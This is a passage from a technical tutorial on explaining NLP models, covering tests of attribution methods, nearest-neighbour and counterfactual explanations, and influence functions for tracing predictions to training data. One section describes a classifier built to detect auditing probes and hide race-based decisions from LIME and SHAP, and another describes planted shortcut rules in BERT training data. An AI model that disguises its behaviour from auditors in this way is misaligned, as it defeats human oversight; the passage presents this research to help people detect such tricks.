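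This makes masking a fair test for Steerling-8B, but it doesn't guarantee good scores. The model's input scores come from Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This method uses blends of the mask token's embedding and each word's embedding, which training did not cover. The developers' four interpretability measures evaluate the concepts, not the input scores, so they don't show how well those scores predict the effect of masking a word.

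### Tests with a known answer

Some tests create a situation in which the right answer is known, instead of relying on removal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so an explanation of what it had learned should have changed completely. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals on the way back, still produced nearly the same crisp outlines, much as an edge detector would. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of a properly trained network.

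Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. A method can react to every weight in the network and still give the wrong words high scores. (Random networks serve as a control for methods that look at neurons, too.)

Planted shortcuts are a more demanding test of attribution methods. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) added artificial rules to the training data of text classifiers. In the simplest rule, a special token determines the label. In others, the label depends on whether two tokens appear together or on the order in which they appear. After confirming that the trained model followed the rule, they checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens highest.

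Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on the simplest rule, and the results varied between BERT and an older type of network, so Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure for each new combination of task and model. The test is convincing because it checks only whether a method finds a rule about one or two tokens. That is what someone looking for such faults needs to know, but most predictions depend on many words in more complicated ways.

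### When methods disagree

Users often get conflicting explanations, with no known answer to check them against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered this in their work. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, news texts and images. The methods frequently disagreed on measures such as how many top-ranked input features two methods shared and whether the signs matched. Practitioners mostly resolved disagreements by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they liked best.

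Some of this disagreement is harmless, because methods such as occlusion and Shapley values measure different things, and a test has to match what the method measures. A user who doesn't know what each method measures can't tell this harmless disagreement from a real conflict.

Rankings can also change when only the model changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with strongly correlated inputs, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on "Hong" and the next one that relies on "Kong". In a survey of 77 public datasets, mainly tables of numbers, 68 percent showed unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable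 inputs tied. The average describes what such models have in common, so someone asking about one model's decision may still want that model's own ranking, even though it may change after retraining.

A model can also be deliberately built to mislead attribution methods. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs, which often look artificial. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that detects whether an input is real or altered, then decides real cases by race and altered ones by a harmless rule. Most of the samples LIME and SHAP used triggered the harmless rule, so their explanations mostly reflected that rule. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

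These experiments used tables of personal data, but a text with words missing should be even easier to detect. So an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't rely on LIME or SHAP if the model's owner has a reason to cheat. Replacing the removed words with more natural ones would make the trick harder, though probably not impossible.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under three assumptions, even faithful scores can be useless for working out what the model would do if one input changed, which is a very common use of them.

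- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
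- The model comes from a flexible class, which contains functions with any chosen behaviour inside that range and simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Suppose a user has a rule for telling from an attribution score whether a model's output rises or falls as the input increases. According to the theorem, the rule's lowest success rate across rising models and its lowest success rate across falling models add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

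A single input with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0 is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0, regardless of the outputs in between. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 3 at 2, where it is still rising. In another, the output starts at 0, climbs to 4 when the input is 1, and falls to 3 at 2, where it is still falling. The input gets a score of 3 in both models, although increasing it slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. In a third model, the output is 3 at both 0 and 2, so the score is zero even though the output is rising steeply at 2. The same examples can be built with more inputs by giving the others no effect, and linearity ensures that the score stays the same.

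So a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input is irrelevant. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were no better than guessing on images.

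The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, and their scores are still correct as shares of the difference from the baseline. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. The theorem also doesn't quite fit text, because its argument needs inputs with more than a few possible values. Embeddings vary continuously, but a word is either present or absent. The same problem still occurs with words. For example, "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 despite its large effect.

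Bilodeau and colleagues respond to the theorem by defining the task exactly and then querying the model. To find out whether a small change in one input can move the output by more than some threshold, they test random values in the allowed range and check whether any of them moves it that far. This never gives a false alarm, and if the output can't change too abruptly, the chance of missing a real effect shrinks with every try. For a 5 percent change in the input and a 1 percent threshold, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection after five tries. Reaching the same chance with ten inputs varying together takes about 20,000 tries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

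A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on "The" at the start of a review can test this by taking a few hundred real reviews, writing each one with and without that opening, and counting how often the label changes. This test doesn't require attribution scores, although they may be the reason for the suspicion.

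## Explaining with similar examples and minimally changed inputs

One way to explain a classifier is to compare whole texts, such as reviews with and without an opening "The", instead of using scores. Other explanations also use whole texts, either training examples or edited copies of the input.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour explanation of "The film was not bad" takes four steps:

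1. After training, run every training review through the model and store its internal vector and its label.
2. Run the new sentence through the model and take the vector from the same layer.
3. Measure the distance from this vector to each stored one.
4. Show the *k* closest reviews and their labels.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the sentence has the vector (3, 1), and the stored vectors are (3, 2) for "not bad at all", (2, 1) for "not a bad cast" and (1, 1) for "a bad film". The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. The conformity score is the share of neighbours with the predicted label. The predicted label is positive, as are two of the three neighbours, so the score is 2/3. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats this score as a measure of how much the training data supports a decision.

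These neighbours play no part in the prediction, which comes from the model's output layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) instead classified inputs according to their neighbours at several layers. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied this method to text, with 75 neighbours per layer. Accuracy hardly changed. On sentences from film reviews, an LSTM (an older type of network) got 86.6 percent right instead of 86.7. But the neighbours were little use as explanations, because Wallace and colleagues found none that a person could interpret, either for film reviews or for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. Showing these examples would have been faithful, since they determined the label, but not plausible.

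The conformity score was more useful. Wallace and colleagues used it for leave-one-out, scoring each word by how much removing it lowered conformity instead of probability. They put "terribly" in front of words like "awesome" in 66 positive reviews and ranked the words in each review, with 1 as the most negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 with ordinary leave-one-out and 7.9 with conformity. Redundant words still scored close to zero, as in ordinary leave-one-out.

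The neighbours also depend on the similarity measure. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested 14 measures. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, which should change the neighbours. Measures that combined the vectors from all layers failed this test. Another test checked whether the nearest example had the predicted label. The cosine between last-layer vectors, which compares only their directions, scored 0.89 out of 1, while the dot product of the same vectors scored 0.58. Dot products favour long vectors. For example, with the input (1, 1), a stored vector of (4, 0) scores 4, while a stored vector identical to the input scores only 2.

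The cosine between loss gradients scored highest, at 0.996. It compares how two examples would change the model's weights during training. The gradients depend on the examples' labels, which gives this measure an advantage in a test about labels. Influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects an output, scored only 0.37. The low score isn't necessarily a fault, because an example can affect a prediction without resembling the input.

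### Language models that retrieve examples

In a kNN language model, retrieved examples contribute directly to the next-word probabilities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, stored a vector for the context at every position in the training text, together with the word that came next. For a new context, the model retrieves the nearest stored ones and computes:

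p_kNN(word) = sum of e^(−distance) over neighbours followed by that word ÷ sum of e^(−distance) over all neighbours

p(word) = λ × p_kNN(word) + (1 − λ) × p_model(word)

As an invented example, suppose the context is "The film was not" and it has three neighbours. Two continue with "bad", at distances 1 and 2, and one continues with "good", at distance 1. Then p_kNN("bad") is (0.37 + 0.14) / 0.87, or about 0.58. If the ordinary model gives "bad" a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is about 0.29. The ordinary model contributes 0.15 of this, the nearer "bad" neighbour 0.11 and the farther one 0.04, allowing for rounding.

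Khandelwal and colleagues stored 103 million positions and used 1,024 neighbours per prediction, which reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12. The examples helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. We can calculate exactly how much each example contributed to a prediction, but with λ at 0.25, most of the weight stays with the ordinary model, whose predictions the examples don't explain. The examples also don't account for all of the improvement. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55 percent of it without retrieval, by combining two of the model's own internal representations.

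### Representer points

An ordinary classifier doesn't retrieve examples, but Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that its logits can still take the form of a sum over training examples:

logit = sum over all training examples *i* of αᵢ × (fᵢ · f)

Here f is the input's last-layer vector, fᵢ is the training example's, and the dot product measures their similarity. For the usual classification loss,

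αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2*rn*)

where yᵢ is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if not, pᵢ is the model's probability for the class, *n* is the number of examples and *r* is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Training settles when the penalty's pull towards zero exactly balances the examples' pull on these weights. At that point, the weights are themselves a weighted sum of the training vectors, and multiplying them by f gives the formula. Examples that the model already fits almost perfectly have an α near zero, so the difficult ones count most.

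Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example "not bad at all" has an α of 0.5 and a similarity of 4 to the input, so it adds 2.0 to the positive logit. "A bad film" has an α of −0.3 and a similarity of 3, so it subtracts 0.9. "A lovely film" has an α of 0.3 and a similarity of 1, so it adds 0.3. The three contributions sum to a logit of 1.4. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the logit excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory. When a network labelled a disappointed film review negative, the top excitatory example was another negative review. The top inhibitory example was a positive review whose negative language was about a character in the film.

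The split is exact only if training included the penalty and the last layer has converged. For an existing model, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to imitate the original outputs, which worked almost perfectly on an image classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method uses only the last layer's representations. The formula treats these representations as fixed, although they also came from training. Deleting "not bad at all" and retraining would therefore not simply subtract 2.0, because the other examples' α values and all the vectors could change.

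### Similar text, identical text and influence

Similarity is a relation between two vectors, and it does not show that the model learned its answer from a particular example. A user who sees a training review much like their own may conclude that it does. A text search can check whether the training data contains the same words. The claim that an example changed the model is different from both, because it concerns what would have happened if training had left that example out.

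Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a search for identical text. It compares an answer from OLMo, a language model with public training data, with all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches with the lowest combined token frequencies, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and unusual.
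3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer because the index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A single lookup therefore lands next to the longest match.

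In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the search found one step of its calculation word for word in the training data. The match does not show whether the model memorised that step or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

A missing match doesn't rule out a source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks up the matching text, so for passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

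### Minimal edits

A counterfactual edit should change the label (validity), alter little of the input (closeness) and read naturally (fluency). *iFlip* (2026), which refines edits through repeated feedback, measures validity by the share of edits that flip the label, closeness by the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, and fluency by how predictable the edited text is to GPT-2. A simpler measure of closeness is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to produce the edited text, divided by the length of the original.

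In the running example, the label is positive when the gap between the logits is above zero. The outputs are invented:

| Edited sentence | Output | Label flips | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was not bad | +2 | no | 1 of 5 |
| The film was not | −1 | yes | 1 of 5 |
| The film was bad | −3 | yes | 1 of 5 |
| The film was not good | −2 | yes | 1 of 5 |
| The movie was bad | −3 | yes | 2 of 5 |
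| I hated it | −4 | yes | 5 of 5 |

"The film was not" is a fragment, and "The movie was bad" unnecessarily changes "film" to "movie". The remaining edits, "The film was bad" and "The film was not good", are equally close to the original, "The film was not bad". The first suggests that the label was due to "not", and the second that it was due to "bad". Each edit shows that one change is enough to flip the label while the other words stay the same. Neither identifies a single cause, because the label depends on both words. The second edit also introduces the effect of "good" itself, as any replacement word would.

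*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method for finding such edits automatically. MiCE first trains a text generator to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. It then masks the words with the largest gradients and has the generator fill the gaps to suit the opposite label. It tries 15 versions at each of several masking levels, keeps the three most promising and repeats this for up to three rounds, stopping if the label flips. Editing one film review takes about 15 seconds.

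MiCE flipped the prediction for every film review it tried, changing 17 percent of the words on average. For questions about a reading passage, it succeeded 92 percent of the time but changed 33 percent of the words, which is too many to call the edits minimal. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to flip the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which studies counterfactuals that models write to explain themselves, also uses "minimal" only in a relative sense. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses tables of data, where one can define the closest input that flips the decision and measure how far an edit overshoots it. Text allows far too many edits to search exhaustively for the closest one.

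MiCE changed the "7/10" at the end of a glowing review to "4/10", and the classifier then called the review negative. Across 902 reviews that needed only small edits, MiCE changed ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may ignore a review's content when there is a rating. The edit shows only that changing the rating was enough to change the prediction for this review. Testing whether the classifier ignores the content would also require keeping the rating and rewriting the text.

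On 76 reviews, MiCE changed only 30 percent of the words that human editors had changed, although the edits were of similar size. The editors were trying to change the review's true sentiment, while MiCE's edits were meant to change the classifier's label, so the low overlap is not a failure.

### Edits that leave the label alone

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to make requested types of edits, such as negations or deletions. The edits aren't designed to flip any particular model's label, so users have to run a model on each edit to learn how that model behaves. An edit that leaves the label unchanged can also reveal an error, as when a sentiment classifier still labels "It is great for no one" positive. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice needs example pairs for training, which many tasks lack.

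Wu and colleagues also tested whether such edits could tell people something new. Thirteen graduate students saw SHAP scores for a model that detects duplicate questions and tried out edits of their own. They then predicted the model's output on further edits. On Polyjuice edits chosen because they contradicted the SHAP scores, the students were wrong 45 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. So the SHAP scores and their own edits had left large gaps in their understanding of the model. The study didn't test whether seeing the Polyjuice edits would have filled those gaps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual measures, flip rates and text similarity, because they don't show whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's output.

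### Changing a whole concept

Some questions are about a concept rather than a word, such as how much a restaurant review's rating depends on the service. Comparing reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it could mislead, because restaurants with good service may also have better food. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) tests two solutions. In the first, a language model writes a counterfactual, a version of the review in which only the service changes. The second, called matching, substitutes an existing review that has the desired service and is otherwise similar. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating counterfactuals.

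To test both, they used reviews that people had already edited in this way. They measured how far each method's estimate of the effect on a model's star rating was from the estimate based on the human edit. These are average errors over five models and three measures of distance, using either one comparison text or the average over ten:

| Comparison text | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
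| Rewritten by ChatGPT, given three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matched by a specially trained model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired service, or other changed concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching, which is limited by the reviews available. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of the single best match fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Without those edits, averaging over ten random reviews did almost as well as the single best match, with an error of 0.54.

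## Tracing a prediction to training examples

A training review can be similar to "The film was not bad" without having affected its label. The most direct test is to retrain the classifier without one review, such as "not bad at all", and compare the two models. If the positive logit drops from 2.0 to 1.9 (invented numbers), that review contributed 0.1. This test, called leave-one-out retraining, resembles occlusion but removes a training example instead of an input word. It takes far more computation, because scoring a million training reviews requires a million training runs.

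Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were removed, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them from the 1970s on, mostly for small linear models. Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples. An example's loss, L, is low when the model gives its correct label a high probability. Koh and Liang work out how the weights would change without an example *z* as follows:

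1. Give *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε × L(*z*). Setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z*.
2. At a minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. It must stay zero as ε changes, so the weights have to shift to compensate.
3. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(*z*) = 0. Here ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss.
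4. Solving for the shift gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(*z*).
5. Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the effect of removal on the weights. A dot product with the gradient of the loss on the query (the prediction in question) turns this into the effect on that loss.

The result is:

estimated rise in query loss without *z* = (1/*n*) × ∇L(query) · H⁻¹∇L(*z*)

The training gradient, ∇L(*z*), measures how sensitive the loss on *z* is to each weight. Examples that the model already fits almost perfectly have little influence because their gradient is close to zero. The query gradient shows which changes in the weights would alter the prediction. The inverse Hessian accounts for how changing the weights would affect the loss on the other training examples. The weights hardly move in directions where the average loss curves steeply, since even a small shift would make the model much worse on the rest of the data,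 but they can move a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) interpret a positive influence score to mean that a text classifier would be less confident in its prediction without the training example, and a negative score to mean that it would be more confident.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is half the squared distance, the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε is 6. Multiplying by −1/4 gives an estimated shift of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, whereas the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimated shift is a quarter too small because the Hessian still includes the curvature contributed by the 10. For a mean of *n* values the shortfall is 1/*n*,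 which is negligible for a million values.

The last step adds another error because it extends the slope of the loss in a straight line, even though the loss is a curve. If the query is the value 2, its loss is 2 at the original mean and 0 after removal. The formula predicts a drop of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which would make the loss −1, but a squared distance can't be negative.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of actual retraining. On handwritten digits, the two agreed closely for logistic regression. The correlation was 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not finished training, but it had only 2,616 weights.

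Influence can also help find the source of an error. In one experiment, researchers took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on this data to predict readmission was wrong about many other children. For one of these wrong predictions, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The problem had not been apparent from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children.

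Influence explains how a model came to behave as it does, but not how it computes an output. If removing the training review "not bad at all" would lower the positive logit by 0.1, the classifier may have learned from this review to combine "not" with "bad", or only that "not" is common in positive reviews. The influence score can be the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires tests on the input or inside the network.

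### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. GPT-2 small has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert.

The solution that takes the least computation is to leave out the curvature and use the dot product of the two gradients. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradient similarity. It can get even the sign of an example's influence wrong. Suppose a model has two weights, the query gradient is (2, 1), and training examples A and B have the gradients (1, 1) and (2, −1). Both dot products are 3, so the examples look equally helpful. Suppose also that the average loss has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Dividing each weight's product by its curvature gives 2/4 + 1/0.25 = 4.5 for A and 4/4 − 1/0.25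 = −3 for B, which means B counts against the prediction.

TracIn, a method from 2020, also uses plain dot products, but for a different reason. When the model takes a training step on an example, the query loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients at that moment. TracIn adds up these amounts over copies of the model saved at different stages of training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and dot products of 3 and 0.5 at two stages, the example gets a score of 0.35.

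TrackStar restores some of the curvature information. It compresses each gradient with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products. It then estimates which directions are common to many gradients and gives those directions less weight. It also scales all gradients to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate the results.

K-FAC stays closer to the original formula. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and it treats each layer separately. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from a trillion to two million. EK-FAC makes another pass through the data to correct the scale of the curvature in each direction. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues,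 K-FAC and EK-FAC scores correlated at 0.97 or higher, so they used K-FAC, which needs less computation.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that EK-FAC had the best trade-off between accuracy and computing time on a small language model. An older approximation, Arnoldi, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of query and training example. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since run several such methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. But each of their speed tests scored only about 260,000 tokens of training text, while OLMo's training data has 4.6 trillion.

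### Following the training run

All the methods so far except TracIn use only the finished model. Unrolling follows the effect of an example through the rest of training. Skipping the example at one step would slightly change the resulting weights, and every later step would change that difference. For a single weight, a step with learning rate η and curvature H multiplies the difference by (1 − ηH). With η = 0.1 and H = 2, the factor is 0.8, and after ten steps about 11 percent of the difference remains. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that unrolling can therefore account for when the model trained on an example and how the learning rate changed.

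The SOURCE method splits the training run into a few segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE saves computation by assuming that gradient and curvature statistics stay the same within each segment.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this approximation. It works backwards from the query loss through every training step, reloading the model's state at each one, and adds up the effect of each example's weight. This gives the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to all the example weights at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such derivative is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

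Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of Gemma-2B's fine-tuning examples and retrained the model each time. MAGIC's predictions of the loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while EK-FAC and another popular method, TRAK, did no better than guessing. However, each query to MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, so explaining a thousand predictions would take as much compute as thousands of training runs. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard training often doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by training for a few hundred steps first, but the method then can't attribute anything to the examples in those steps.

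Unrolling must also match the training procedure. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected this mismatch and compared the scores with the effect of actually leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, the correction raised the correlation from 0.480 to 0.842 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, it raised the correlation from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the example was omitted, which would make it harder to trace an answer to a document from early in a long pretraining run.

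| Method | Treatment of curvature | Cost beyond basic gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | ignores it | none |
| TracIn | ignores it | gradients at several stages of training |
| TrackStar | estimates it from compressed gradients | one pass through the data |
| EK-FAC | two small matrices per layer, with a correction | two passes through the data |
| SOURCE | treats it as constant within each segment | estimates for each segment |
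| MAGIC | follows it through every step | 3 to 5 times the training cost per query |

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and a large network's loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian undefined or misleading. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that, with such remedies, the scores estimate something other than the effect of leaving an example out and retraining.

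Random variation between training runs is harder to fix. Two runs on the same data produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the examples differ. Suppose the positive logit varies by about 0.3 between runs and removing one review changes it by 0.01 (invented numbers). Detecting that change would require averaging over thousands of runs. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that most attribution methods can therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average. To predict how removing an example would change one specific model, they fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the removal can change the result.

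Influence scores can also miss the effects of groups. If a model learns a pattern from ten reviews that all contain it, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all ten would erase the pattern. Even without such redundancy, the error can grow as more examples are removed. In the example of the mean, the scores predict 2.75 after removing both 3 and 10, but the true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. That error is 1.25, compared with 0.5 for removing only the 10. MAGIC's predictions also became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 percent of the data instead of 1 percent.

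### The first results on large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the influential passages mostly shared surface features with the query, although the similarities were more abstract in larger models. Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores only against a substitute for retraining. They also studied pretrained models, so their results help explain how a model became able to give a response, but not why the finished chat assistant preferred that response to another.

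*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) measured how much documents containing 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question had a mostly distinct set of influential documents. A document often had a similar influence on all mathematical questions of the same type, and the most influential documents often demonstrated a method with formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned general procedures instead of retrieving answers to the mathematical questions.

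This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the scores being right. A document that supported the answer was among the top 500 for only 30 to 55 percent of the factual questions. Either the models had learned the facts from less obvious documents or the method had missed the important ones, and nobody could tell which without knowing where the models had learned those facts.

### Removing a property and testing for it

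Sindlinger and colleagues created cases in which they knew where the model had learned something. Their study has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and remove every sentence that contains it from the training data.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on the reduced data. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, because the model must have learned these from the removed sentences.
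3. Score the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

The test items are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking orders training sentences by influence contrast, a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The models had GPT-2 architectures and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, the researchers scored a sample of five million sentences.

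As a baseline, they used BM25, a method from search engines that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model at all. These are the best results for the largest models:

| Property | Best influence method, top ten correct | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
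| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

BM25 gets a perfect score on "himself" because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for that pronoun. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scores about as high as one that also mentions Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

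The 86 percent figure also warrants caution. In the larger models, removing sentences with the "there are" pattern hardly reduced accuracy, perhaps because the filter missed some of them. The figure therefore probably rests on relatively few test pairs.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant too. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but shows that "his" goes with "boy". A model could well learn from such indirect evidence, so a low score in the table doesn't mean that the remaining sentences were irrelevant to the prediction.

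Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and just 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition in step 2. Among the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for influence, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris or France, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

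The many single-entity sentences may also reflect how the model answers, since a model that has often read about France may find "France" a likely answer whatever the question. Counting only sentences with both entities as correct is strict, because for rarer entities the researchers had also removed the sentences that mentioned just one. Still, a user who wants to know where a model learned that Paris is in France would mostly see sentences that don't state the fact.

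K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. For the "himself" and "anymore" patterns, the rankings worked well only with the contrast. This is a practical problem because someone explaining an ordinary output has no incorrect version to subtract. The experiments trained each model only once and used small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

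### Changing the influential examples

If a training example affected a behaviour, removing it and retraining the model should change that behaviour. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested this on small GPT-2-style models in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then selects the training passages on which the two copies differ most. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages from a collection of literary texts and trained the model again. The generated text became less likely when DABGO had chosen the passages than when BM25 or TrackStar had. However, the test covered only four generated texts.

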